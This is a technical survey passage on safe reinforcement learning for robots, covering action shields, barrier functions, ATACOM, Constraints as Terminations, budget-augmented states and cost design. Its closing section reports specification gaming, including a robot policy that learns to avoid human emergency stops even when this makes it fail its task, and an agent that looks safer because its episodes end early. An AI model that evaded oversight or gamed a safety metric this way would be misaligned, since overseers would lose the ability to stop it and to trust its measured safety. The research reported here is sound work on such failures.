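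Suppose the wheeled robot is 0.6 m from a hazard and must stay at least 0.1 m away. The robot can stop instantly, and its action is the distance it moves towards the hazard in one step, from −1 m (backwards) to 1 m. Only actions from −1 to 0.5 are safe, but the policy outputs 0.8.

With *masking*, the agent can choose only safe actions. If it picks from a list, such as "left", "right" and "stop", the program sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others until they add to 1. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the full range of actions into the safe range:

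$$\tilde a = \tilde a_{\min} + (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{\tilde a_{\max} - \tilde a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's choice, $\tilde a$ is the action the robot takes, and $\tilde a_{\min}$ and $\tilde a_{\max}$ are the ends of the safe range. The paper's version requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. In the example, the safe range becomes −0.5 to 0.5, so a choice of 0.8 becomes 0.4. The robot also can no longer reverse by more than 0.5 m, even though reversing is safe.

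With *replacement*, the agent can propose any action, and the program swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that need not resemble it. The substitute can be drawn at random from the safe actions, here anything from −1 to 0.5, or come from a failsafe controller that stops the robot.

With *projection*, the robot takes the safe action closest to the proposal, which here is 0.5. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are items on a list.

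These methods also change what the agent explores. If an untrained policy proposes every distance from −1 to 1 with equal probability, a quarter of its proposals are unsafe. Projection turns all of those into 0.5, whereas random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe actions. A projected action also leaves the robot 0.1 m from the hazard, where only stopping and reversing are safe. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projection likewise had very few safe actions available after a few unsafe proposals in a row.

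The designer also has to decide how the agent learns from a step in which it proposed 0.8 but the robot moved 0.5. Recording the proposal with the reward that followed makes 0.8 look as good as 0.5, unless the designer subtracts a penalty for the unsafe proposal. Recording the executed action instead is accurate, but it causes problems for algorithms such as PPO that assume all their data came from the current policy. The designer can also train the agent on both the penalised proposal and the executed action.

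### A comparison on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum upright with a single action, and the state is the pendulum's angle and rate of rotation. In the other, a quadrotor drone that can move only in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone task has six state variables and two actions.

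The experiments used five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO), with ten random seeds for each configuration. Each training run lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All three methods used the same set of verified safe states, so any difference between them came from how they changed the actions. In the main comparison, the replacement method chose a safe action at random.

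None of the protected agents broke the safety requirement. The unprotected ones did, even after their training had converged. On the quadrotor, averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking. It also changed the agent's action much less often than projection did. (Masking has no equivalent figure, because it limits every choice. Krasowski and colleagues measured how far it shrank the set of available actions instead.)

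Results also depended on which action and reward were recorded for training. A constant penalty for unsafe proposals gave the best results for both replacement and projection, and agents trained this way earned more reward than the average for unprotected agents. Without the penalty, projection did much worse than replacement. Training on the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because a random substitute is usually further from anything the policy would have chosen.

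Adding the penalty means choosing a weight again. But a bad choice now only slows learning or lowers the reward, because the safety check blocks unsafe actions whatever the weight is.

The ranking may not hold in general, since both tasks are small. Masking was also at a disadvantage because it could use only a safe range centred on the full range. Krasowski and colleagues report that it works well when the agent picks from a list of actions, and they cite a study of adaptive cruise control in which masking learned slightly faster than projection. The finding that safety did not reduce reward may also be specific to these tasks, since a drone that hovers well is also safe. In a room full of hazards, a robot often earns more reward by taking unsafe shortcuts.

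They recommend replacement, and projection mainly when a suitable barrier function or predictive controller already exists. Projection solves an optimisation problem at every step, and small numerical errors can leave that problem without a solution, so projection needs a backup anyway.

The hardest part is usually the safety check itself. One long-established way of computing the safe states becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. The method in this comparison scales better, but converting its output into a usable form was still too expensive for larger systems. The guarantee also depends on a model that covers everything the real system might do, and on sensors whose errors stay within known bounds. If the check is too cautious, the agent may be left with only trivial options, like a self-driving car that stays parked at the roadside. (A later section covers shields that adapt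 when a robot's dynamics change.)

### Barrier functions as a filter on actions

A control barrier function $h$, as described earlier, is zero or positive exactly when the system is safe, and its condition limits how fast $h$ may fall. Many projection methods use this condition as their safety check. At each step, the program finds the action $\tilde a$ closest to the proposal $a$ that satisfies it:

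$$\min_{\tilde a}\ \|\tilde a - a\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\big(m(s) + b(s)\,\tilde a\big) \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

The term $m(s)$ is how the state would change without any action, and $b(s)\,\tilde a$ is the change the action adds. Systems of this form are *control-affine*. Because the action enters the constraint linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

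In the earlier example, when a hazard is 0.9 m away, the robot may approach it at up to 0.9 m/s. If the policy outputs a velocity of 1.5 m/s toward the hazard and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.9 m/s and keeps the sideways speed the same. The filter doesn't change actions that move the robot away from the hazard.

The designer needs a model of the system and a differentiable $h$, and finding $h$ is hard when obstacles move. The computation can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If the model is only approximate, the designer can add a bounded disturbance to it, which makes the filter more cautious.

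*Model predictive control* is the other common basis for projection. The program searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If it finds none, the robot continues with the last sequence that worked. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep this guarantee when obstacles move.

### ATACOM

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", gives the agent a new set of actions that are all safe. It doesn't need a backup policy or have to solve an optimisation problem at each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) analyses the method and reports tests on a real robot arm.

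The designer writes the requirement as $k(s) \le 0$. The method then adds a *slack variable* $\mu \ge 0$, which turns the inequality into an equation:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

For the wheeled robot, $k$ can be minus the clearance, so $\mu$ equals the clearance. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. The robot is safe as long as the system moves along this surface and the slack stays at or above zero. The agent therefore chooses only among directions along the surface, the *tangent* directions.

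To keep the slack from falling below zero, the method lets it change at the rate

$$\dot\mu = \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu, \qquad \alpha(\mu) = e^{\beta\mu} - 1,$$

where $u_\mu$ is an artificial control and $\beta$ sets the width of the safety margin. Since $\alpha(0) = 0$, the slack stops changing when it reaches zero.

If the robot can set its speed towards the hazard, $u_s$, directly, then staying on the surface requires $u_s + \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu = 0$. Choosing a tangent direction of length 1 gives

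$$u_s = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;u,$$

where $u$ is the agent's choice. With $\beta = 1$ per metre, a choice of 1 m/s towards the hazard becomes 0.82 m/s at a clearance of 0.9 m, 0.22 m/s at 0.2 m and 0.05 m/s at 0.05 m. A smaller $\beta$ slows the robot further from the hazard.

The full controller handles many constraints and robots that drift:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J^{\dagger}\big(k(s)+\mu\big) \;+\; B\,u$$

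The matrix $J$ describes how the controls change $k + \mu$, and $J^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that also exists for non-square matrices. The first term cancels the drift $\psi$, which is how the constraints would change without any action. The second term pulls the system back if it has left the surface, at a rate set by $\lambda$. The third term is the agent's choice, which $B$ converts into movement along the surface.

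ATACOM needs known, control-affine dynamics and differentiable constraints. In practice, a robot also can't be at the edge of more constraints at once than it has independent actions. As with a barrier function, the constraint has to account for momentum. Liu and colleagues prove that violations stay bounded when disturbances are bounded, which is weaker than proving that there are none. They used ATACOM to fine-tune a policy on a real arm playing air hockey, whereas earlier work had only run policies trained in advance.

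At a clearance of 0.2 m, the formula for $u_s$ slows the robot to 0.22 m/s whether it is approaching the hazard or retreating, so a robot near the hazard has trouble getting away. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by calculating whether the proposed action would increase $k$. If it wouldn't, they switch that constraint off for the step, in practice by replacing $\alpha(\mu)$ with a large number. At 0.2 m the robot then approaches at 0.22 m/s but retreats at almost 1 m/s. The original guarantee still holds if the model and the constraints are exact.

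They tested the change on three simulated tasks: air hockey with a full robot arm, air hockey with a simpler arm that moves in a plane, and a quadrotor following a moving target around a large cylinder. Over 15 training runs per method, the directional version learned faster and generally finished with better performance. Violations were close to zero throughout. The directional version had more of them in the first stage of training, when it allowed more movement, and usually fewer or about as many later. The full arm may still have broken limits slightly during fast strikes, because the model left out its motors' torque and its low-level controller.

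Unconstrained learning achieved higher task performance on the quadrotor and on one version of the planar game by breaking the constraints, but it learned nothing useful on the full arm. Constraints therefore don't always reduce reward, because they can keep the agent out of regions where it has nothing to learn.

An extension of ATACOM learns the constraint from data when the designer can't write it down. Directional constraints improved learning on the planar game when the agent controlled velocity, but had no clear effect when it controlled acceleration. The agent has to explore before it has a good estimate of the constraint, so it lacks that protection early in training.

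### Cutting off future reward

*Constraints as Terminations*, or CaT, needs no model of the robot. Each violation sets a probability $\delta$ that the agent loses all its reward from that step on:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or 0 if it is within the limit. The function $\operatorname{clip}(\cdot, 0, 1)$ keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is the highest probability that constraint $i$ can produce. After each batch of experience, training moves the scale $c_i^{\max}$ a small part of the way towards the largest violation in that batch. For example, if the scale is 10, the new batch's largest violation is 6, and the old value has a weight of 95%, the scale becomes 9.8.

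Suppose a robot exceeds its torque limit by 4 newton-metres, the scale for torque is 10, and $p = 0.5$. The torque term is $0.5 \times 4/10 = 0.20$. The robot is also 0.3 m/s over its speed limit, with a scale of 0.5 and $p = 0.25$, so the speed term is $0.25 \times 0.3/0.5 = 0.15$. $\delta$ is the larger of the two terms, 0.20.

Training doesn't have to end the episode. It multiplies the reward from that step onwards by $1-\delta$, which has the same effect on average, while the simulated robot carries on and can learn to recover. If the agent expected 50 more reward, it now expects 40. After five such steps in a row, only 33% of the later reward would remain. (This works only if rewards are never negative. Otherwise losing future reward could be an advantage.)

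The ratio $c_i/c_i^{\max}$ has no units, so it stays the same if torque is measured in different units, whereas a Lagrange multiplier depends on the units. The scale also adapts as the agent improves. If the largest torque excess falls from 10 to 5, an excess of 4 produces a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.20, so smaller violations still matter late in training.

Because the formula takes a maximum, a designer can add constraints without making the combined penalty overwhelming. But reducing speed does not lower the agent's penalty at that step until the torque excess drops below 3, the value at which both terms are 0.15.

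Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change the agent's choices either, because a violation then loses 10 times as much reward. However, the agent will still violate a constraint if the gain is large enough. An agent that expects 50 more reward without a shortcut will take one with $\delta = 0.20$ if the shortcut adds more than 12.5, since $0.8 \times 62.5 = 50$. The formula also has no cost limit $d$, so a designer can't specify a requirement such as "at most 25 unsafe steps". The designer can make the constraints stricter or looser by adjusting the probabilities $p_i$, but nobody knows beforehand how many violations will remain.

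*CaT* tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. $p$ was 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, $p$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore early on and learn to satisfy them later. The table gives results in simulation on flat ground, averaged over four training runs.

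| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |
| A version of P3O, the hinge penalty on total cost | 593 | 8% |
| CaT with $p = 1$ for every constraint | 0 | – |
| Reward ends at any violation | 0 | – |

The two strictest versions learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of 60 constraints and so never receives any reward. The gradual version of CaT may work mainly because it avoids this problem.

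On a real obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot, CaT succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A second version, which also expressed the walking task as a constraint, succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Most of the difference in success came from climbing stairs sideways, where the first version often did not attempt the climb and succeeded in 42.5% of attempts, against 85% for the second.

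### One scale for several phases of a task

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* found a weakness in CaT's scaling. In its task, a simulated spacecraft has to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. The spacecraft approaches at about 0.1 m/s, but once it touches the debris, its body should move no faster than 0.01 m/s.

If a designer applies the 0.01 limit throughout, the approach exceeds it by 0.09 m/s in every batch, so the scale settles near 0.09. During the capture, a drift of 0.01 m/s over the limit can threaten the grip. With $p = 0.25$ it produces a probability of only

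$$0.25 \times \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.03.$$

The constraint therefore has almost no effect in the phase that needs it most.

The researchers split it into two constraints, each with its own scale. A loose limit of 0.08 m/s applies all the time, and a tight limit of 0.01 m/s applies only while the arms touch the debris. The scale for the tight limit now comes only from the capture phase, so the same drift has a ratio near 1. With $p = 0.5$, its probability is about 0.5. (Doubling $p$ accounts for a factor of two in this comparison, and the separate scale accounts for the other factor of nine.)

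They also switched off the limits on the debris's own motion until contact, because the spacecraft can't slow the debris before then and would otherwise lose reward at every step. *CaT* similarly applies its walking-style constraints only on flat ground, because a rule that keeps the body level gets in the way of climbing. When the style constraints applied everywhere, success on the obstacle course fell to 34%.

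With the split constraints, the trained spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. It never hit the debris with its body, and it exceeded the contact force limit in 0.27% of steps. A version with one constraint, whose limit switched from loose to tight at contact, succeeded in 23.8%. That version always reached and gripped the debris but usually failed to bring it fully to rest.

This fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't confirm it. The single constraint in that test already had the loose limit during the approach. An approach at 0.1 m/s would exceed it by only 0.02 m/s, not 0.09, so the scale should have distorted the penalty much less than in the calculation above. Something else, such as the sudden change of limit at contact, may have contributed. The study also appears to have trained each version only once.

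The same spacecraft limits its arms with a simple change to the actions. A program multiplies every arm command by a number that is close to 0 far from the debris and rises to nearly 1 close by. Without this limit, the agent might reach out and pull the debris towards itself instead of flying to it. A similar factor in the reward favours keeping the arms still at a distance and tracking the debris up close. Success fell to 97.3% without the limit on the arms, 92.1% without the reward factor and 54.6% without either. Either one alone was mostly enough to teach the right behaviour, but only the limit on the arms rules out the unwanted behaviour whatever the agent has learned.

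### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An ordinary policy depends only on the current state, so it can't take account of how much cost the agent has already incurred. *Saute RL* adds the remaining budget $b_t$ to the state. The budget starts at the limit, $b_0 = d$, and changes after each step:

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

Without discounting, $\gamma_c = 1$ and the formula only subtracts each cost. Discounting makes later costs count for less, so the division increases the remaining budget slightly at each step.

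While the budget is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once the budget is negative, the agent receives a large penalty at every step instead. The penalty depends on all past costs, but one number in the state now summarises them. The problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process again, and any standard learning algorithm can train on it.

Suppose the robot comes to three identical shortcuts in an episode. Each gains one goal but takes 10 unsafe steps, and the budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode. An agent that can see its remaining budget takes two shortcuts and skips the third, because it has only 5 steps left. An agent that can't see its budget or tell the shortcuts apart has to treat all three the same way. Taking all three would use 30 steps, and choosing at random each time would sometimes lead to the same result. To stay within the budget in every episode,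 this agent has to skip them all, so it gains two fewer goals than the first agent.

This approach aims to keep cumulative cost within the limit almost surely, meaning with probability 1. In the earlier fork example, the robot could take the direct route half the time when the limit of 25 applied to average cost. Applying that limit to every episode rules out the direct route, so the robot reaches 31 goals instead of an average of 32.

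The method needs no model of the robot, only the cost at each step. In theory, if the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, the best policy stays within the budget whenever some policy can. In practice, the penalty is finite and learning is imperfect, so a trained agent may still exceed the budget. The agent also has to exceed it during training to learn the consequences. Once the budget is used up, the penalty is the same whatever the robot does, so a robot in a hazard zone has no incentive to leave. With a budget of zero, this happens at the first violation.

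### Guarantees, knowledge and lost reward

The table compares the methods when they work as intended.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Safety during training | Safety of the finished policy | Main source of lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, replacement or projection | A model with known error bounds and a verified set of safe states | No violations | No violations | Safe actions that the check can't verify |
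| ATACOM | Known dynamics and differentiable constraints | Bounded violations under bounded disturbances | The same | Slow movement near the limits |
| CaT | The size of each violation and a maximum probability for it | No guarantee | No guarantee | Avoiding difficult but rewarding moves |
| Budget in the state | The cost at each step and a budget | No guarantee | Within budget in every episode, in theory | Budget left unspent |

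These methods also enforce different requirements, which makes their rewards hard to compare. Action methods usually forbid every violation. If a robot may safely spend 25 steps in hazard zones, a filter that keeps it out entirely gives up reward for no benefit. A policy whose state includes the remaining budget can use those steps. CaT falls between the two, since it discourages every violation but permits those that earn enough reward.

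None of these studies ran all three families on the same task, so they can't show which one loses the least reward. The reported losses depend heavily on the task. Enforcing safety didn't reduce performance on the hovering quadrotor in Krasowski and colleagues' comparison, but it did reduce performance somewhat on the quadrotor that Magliano and colleagues flew around an obstacle.

Of these methods, only those that change actions offer any guarantee during training, so for a robot that learns on real hardware, building a model is probably worth the effort. In a simulator, where violations during training do no harm, CaT and budget methods are much easier to set up. A designer can also combine methods. The limit on the spacecraft's arms required only the distance to the debris, not a full model, and it completely ruled out one dangerous behaviour while CaT discouraged the rest.

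## Why hand-designed costs depend on domain knowledge

The methods in the last two sections enforce a limit on whatever the cost measures. If the cost omits a hazard or registers it too late, better enforcement won't help. A designer who writes a cost by hand therefore has to know a lot about the robot, its surroundings and the ways it can do harm.

### What a hand-written cost contains

The designer first has to decide which variables signal harm. For the wheeled robot this is the distance to the nearest hazard zone, but if the robot carried a tray of glasses, sudden acceleration might matter more. Small choices here can have odd consequences. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes a set of speed-limit tasks in which the cost for a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker counts only forward speed, while the cost for an ant and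 a humanoid counts speed in any direction. The hopper could therefore move backwards at high speed without incurring any cost. This hardly matters while the reward favours moving forward, but it would matter if the goal were behind the robot.

The designer also needs a way to measure these variables. Kwon and colleagues compute their collision cost from the robot's position, the position of every obstacle and a safe distance, and their cost for leaving a permitted area from the robot's position, the area's boundary and a tolerance. A simulator provides all of this exactly, but a real robot's cameras may miss an obstacle behind a door. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* notes that most practical applications lack a continuous measure of violation. A designer can still train in a simulator, but may then be unable to measure the same cost on the real robot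 and check that it stays within the limit.

A suitable collision cost also depends on the hazard's shape. Kwon and colleagues' cost treats each obstacle as a point and begins when the robot comes within a safe distance of it. This works for a round pillar, but a table 2 m long and 0.6 m wide has corners 1.04 m from its centre, so the safe distance has to be at least 1.04 m plus the robot's radius. That puts at least 0.74 m of free floor off limits beside the middle of each long side.

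A threshold determines when a measurement counts as a violation, and one threshold rarely suits every robot. The speed-limit tasks have a separate threshold for each robot, although they all use the usual cost limit of 25.

The designer also has to judge how severe each harm is. *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks for agents that learn from camera images, has two versions of a world with lava. In one, stepping on lava reduces the agent's health, and in the other, any contact ends the episode. Benchmark creators can choose between the two, but the designer of a real system has to find out which one applies.

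In another *HASARD* task, an agent collects weapons but can carry only a limited weight. In the stricter version, an overloaded agent drops everything and has to start collecting again. Agents trained on this version with PPO, which ignores cost, learned to leave the heavier weapons behind, presumably because dropping everything also lost them reward. A separate cost is most useful for harms that don't interfere with the task, such as a scratched wall.

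In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) formally define the designer's job, the *cost design problem*, as finding the cost function whose trained policy gets the highest score $F(\pi)$ for a given constrained task and learning algorithm. The designer can obtain this score only by testing a trained policy. For an ordinary limit, $F$ can be the policy's return if it meets the limit and a large negative number if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues also remark that a slight change in the surroundings or requirements often makes a hand-written reward function fail, so that someone has to write a new one. This probably applies to costs as well, since a cost contains the same kinds of facts.

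### Stopping distance

Dynamics, meaning how the robot moves and how quickly it can change its motion, are easy to leave out because a cost based on distance looks complete without them. A robot that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. If the wheeled robot brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s and 1.0 m to stop from 2 m/s. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

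Suppose the designer tests the robot at 1 m/s and chooses a safety margin that makes cost begin 0.3 m from a hazard zone. A robot that brakes when the cost begins stops 5 cm short of the zone at 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s it enters the zone while still moving at 1.67 m/s. The table adds two ordinary complications, a 0.1-second delay before the brakes respond and a heavy load that halves the braking rate.

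| Speed towards the hazard | Brakes at 2 m/s² | With a 0.1 s delay | With a heavy load and no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.35 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.2 m | 2.0 m |

The 0.3 m margin is long enough in only one of the six cases. A 1 m margin would be long enough in four, but the robot would then incur cost whenever it drove between two zones less than 2 m apart, even very slowly.

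When the margin is shorter than the stopping distance, an agent that can observe its own speed may still learn to brake early enough, but it learns this by entering the zone, and the margin was meant to provide a warning before then.

The designer can instead put the stopping distance into the cost:

$$c_t = \max\left(0,\ \frac{v_t^2}{2a} - z_t\right)$$

Here $z_t$ is the clearance and $v_t$ is the speed towards the hazard, or 0 if the robot is moving away. The cost begins 0.25 m from the zone at 1 m/s and 1.0 m from it at 2 m/s, so one formula suits both speeds. But the designer has to know the braking rate $a$ and measure the closing speed. If the robot later carries the heavy load and nobody updates $a$, the cost begins at half the distance it should.

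*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates states that are safe now from states that will stay safe under the current policy. For example, a robot 0.5 m from an unsafe zone and heading straight for it at 2 m/s is safe now, but it can't stop before entering it.

Some machines have no simple formula for stopping. A walking humanoid, for example, may fall if it halts mid-stride. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains a policy for stopping and then learns, from simulated attempts, which states that policy can stop from. Whether the robot can stop depends on the policy as well as the state, so changing the policy could make the learned estimate wrong.

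### AutoCost and the search for a better cost

For some harms, choosing the cost limit takes little judgement. Wagner and colleagues argue that the limit for catastrophic failure should be zero because no amount of it is acceptable. They also argue that a positive limit confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. But even a simple, correct indicator cost with a limit of zero may not produce a safe policy.

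He et al. tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. Both methods brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when the limit was 0.5 per episode, but they still had violations after training converged when the limit was zero.

With a cost limit of −0.1, CPO had almost no violations, and with −1 it had none, but its reward dropped sharply. No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO always prioritizes reducing cost over increasing reward. In PPO-Lagrangian, a negative limit only makes the multiplier rise somewhat faster, and the results were much the same as with a limit of zero.

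Next, He and colleagues replaced the indicator with the approach cost, which penalizes any movement towards a hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations, but its reward suffered. PPO-Lagrangian ended close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward. The cost suited only one of the two algorithms, so a designer may need to know the algorithm as well as the hazard. They also tried other hand-written costs and report that none gave both zero violations and a good reward.

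Their alternative, AutoCost, searches for the cost automatically. It keeps the indicator as the extrinsic cost $c^{\text{ex}}$, which defines a violation, and adds an intrinsic cost $c^{\text{in}}_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The search solves one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ J_{c^{\text{ex}}}(\pi^*_\theta) \quad\text{where}\quad \pi^*_\theta = \arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ J_{c^{\text{ex}}+c^{\text{in}}_\theta}(\pi)\le d$$

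The inner problem is ordinary constrained training on the sum of the two costs. The outer problem judges the resulting policy by the indicator alone, so a candidate can't win just by adding very little cost of its own. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Generate 50 intrinsic costs at random.
2. For each one, train an agent with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian, and average the violations of the two final policies.
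3. Keep the top 10%, or five candidates, with the fewest violations. If more than five have none, keep the five with the highest reward.
4. Create the next 50 candidates by adding random noise to the parameters of those five or multiplying them by random factors, and return to step 2.

Each candidate is a small neural network with one hidden layer of four units and 41 parameters. Eight inputs would account for that number, with 32 weights into the hidden units, 4 weights out of them and 5 biases. Its inputs come only from the simulated distance sensors that detect hazards.

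The search ran for seven stages in a single environment, where the Point robot drives to goals among hazard zones. None of the first 50 candidates reached zero violations, but more and more did in later stages. The search needed at least 700 training runs, with each algorithm training at least once on each candidate. The runs can be done in parallel, but they still take far more computation than most designers would use for a cost function.

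### How well the searched cost carried over

He and colleagues took the zero-violation candidate with the highest reward and used it unchanged in five other environments. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and a cost limit of zero.

| Robot and task | Obstacles | CPO with the searched cost | PPO-Lagrangian with the searched cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal (used for the search) | Hazard zones | No violations | No violations |
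| Point, Goal | Pillars | No violations | No violations |
| Point, Push | Hazard zones | No violations | No violations |
| Point, Push | Pillars | No violations | No violations |
| Car, Goal | Hazard zones | No violations | No violations |
| Doggo, Goal | Hazard zones | Violations, and no meaningful reward | No violations |

With the Point robot, neither algorithm reached zero violations on the indicator alone, so the searched cost made a clear difference, though it also lowered the reward. The searched cost probably didn't cause CPO's failure on Doggo, the four-legged robot, because CPO earned no meaningful reward there without it either.

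This is good evidence that the cost transfers, but only between similar settings. He et al. caution that the searched cost is tied to the properties and features of Safety Gym. Every test used the same simulator, and the network takes readings from the simulator's hazard sensors as input, so a robot with different sensors would need a new search. They also searched with only two algorithms, and others might need a more cautious cost.

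The searched cost resembled one a person might write. When He and colleagues plotted it around a single hazard, it was high in the area next to the hazard, like a safety margin. They compared it with hand-tuned margins of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 3 times, using PPO-Lagrangian. The margin of 3 reached zero violations, as the searched cost did, but with much less reward. However, they tested nothing between 1.75 and 3, and a margin of 2 or 2.5 might have done nearly as well with far fewer runs than the search's 700.

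During training, neither algorithm brought the sum of the two costs down to the limit of zero, although the violations disappeared. The zero limit therefore constantly pushed the agent away from hazards. When He and colleagues removed the indicator and trained on the searched cost alone, there were far fewer violations than with the indicator alone, but some remained. They suggest that these remained because the search had only tested the two costs together.

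AutoCost removes the need to know how far the cost should extend around a hazard, but it still depends on knowing what the hazard is. Someone had to supply a correct indicator to score the candidates, pick out the sensors that detect hazards, and provide a simulator where thousands of violations do no harm. He et al. say that AutoCost needs no expert knowledge, whereas a hand-tuned margin requires the size of the hazard and the robot's distance from it at every step, which they consider unrealistic in practice.

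According to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), agents often violate constraints during training because they underestimate future cost in dangerous regions. The paper's method, MICE, adds an intrinsic cost to correct this underestimation, and the paper reports significantly fewer violations. In the earlier AutoCost method, the intrinsic cost mainly acts as a margin instead.

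### Obstacles larger than those in training

A cost can also fail when the hazard changes after training. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars with a radius of 30 mm, then tested it with radii of up to 55 mm. The pillars stood in nearly the same places in every episode, but the arm couldn't observe their size or exact position.

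One group of agents received a penalty only for touching a pillar. Another group also received a penalty whenever the arm was within 80 mm of a pillar, and this penalty grew with the square of the arm's distance inside that margin. That group would also have received a penalty if the arm had risen above the pillars, but it never did. The table shows how often each group reached the goal without a collision, averaged over 30 training runs.

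| Pillar radius | Collision penalty only | With the proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

At the training size, the groups did not differ significantly, so a designer who tested only at that size would have had little reason to prefer either. However, agents with only the collision penalty passed an average of 9.6 mm from the pillars, because each step slightly reduced their reward and the shortest safe path nearly touches the surface. The others stayed 47.9 mm away, enough to allow for a 25 mm increase in radius.

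The penalty specified a margin of 80 mm, but the agents kept a margin of only 47.9 mm because a wider detour would have taken more steps. Their paths were already about 19% longer than those of the first group. A designer who needs a certain clearance therefore has to measure the clearance that the trained policy keeps. The weight on the penalty also matters, since 3 of 10 agents failed to learn to reach the goal when Hao doubled it.

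Raising the collision penalty was a poor substitute. At the largest radius, agents succeeded in 8.8% of episodes with a penalty 25 times as large and in 18.0% with one 50 times as large. The larger penalty is still zero outside the pillar, so it gives an agent that isn't colliding little reason to move further away. Letting the agents observe the pillars' size and position didn't help much either. Agents that could observe both but were trained with only the collision penalty still collided in 83.1% of episodes at the largest radius.

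Hao argues that in constrained reinforcement learning, a policy that meets a limit on collision cost at the training size has no guaranteed margin at larger sizes, unless the cost itself depends on clearance. This follows from the definition of an indicator cost. But Hao didn't test any constrained methods, and in practice such a method might leave some margin by accident.

The size of the collapse may also be specific to this set-up. The simulated arm could pass through a pillar for a penalty of only 0.2 per step, so going through one often reduced the total reward less than a detour would. Hao also didn't try training with pillars of many sizes, which is an obvious alternative when a designer knows sizes will vary.

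A conventional planner that is given the pillars' positions and radius never collided and succeeded in 90% of episodes at every pillar size, though its paths were more than twice as long. The learned policy has a fixed buffer, so the designer of the penalty must know roughly how much the obstacles might grow.

### Meeting the limit while defeating its purpose

Reinforcement learning agents often exploit gaps between what a designer wrote and what the designer wanted. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases with a flawed reward from cases where the designers left some constraint implicit and the agent broke it. A cost function makes constraints explicit, but only the ones the designer thought of. There is less evidence about gaps in costs than about gaps in rewards, though several recent studies examine closely related problems.

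A robot that needs fewer emergency stops from a person is not necessarily a better robot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) found that if training treats each stop as the end of all future reward, the robot is stopped less often but also completes its task less often. The loss of future reward outweighs everything else, so the policy learns to avoid stops even if it fails the task. This happened even when the fine-tuning reward was zero throughout. The paper's solution is to end the episode at a stop but still count the reward that the robot could have expected afterwards.

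Eckel and colleagues found an agent that looked safer because its episodes ended early. In the hopper's speed-limit task, an episode ends if the robot falls. During the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower average cost than a rival method, but its episodes were also much shorter. When they measured the longest run of speeding as a share of episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian was clearly worse.

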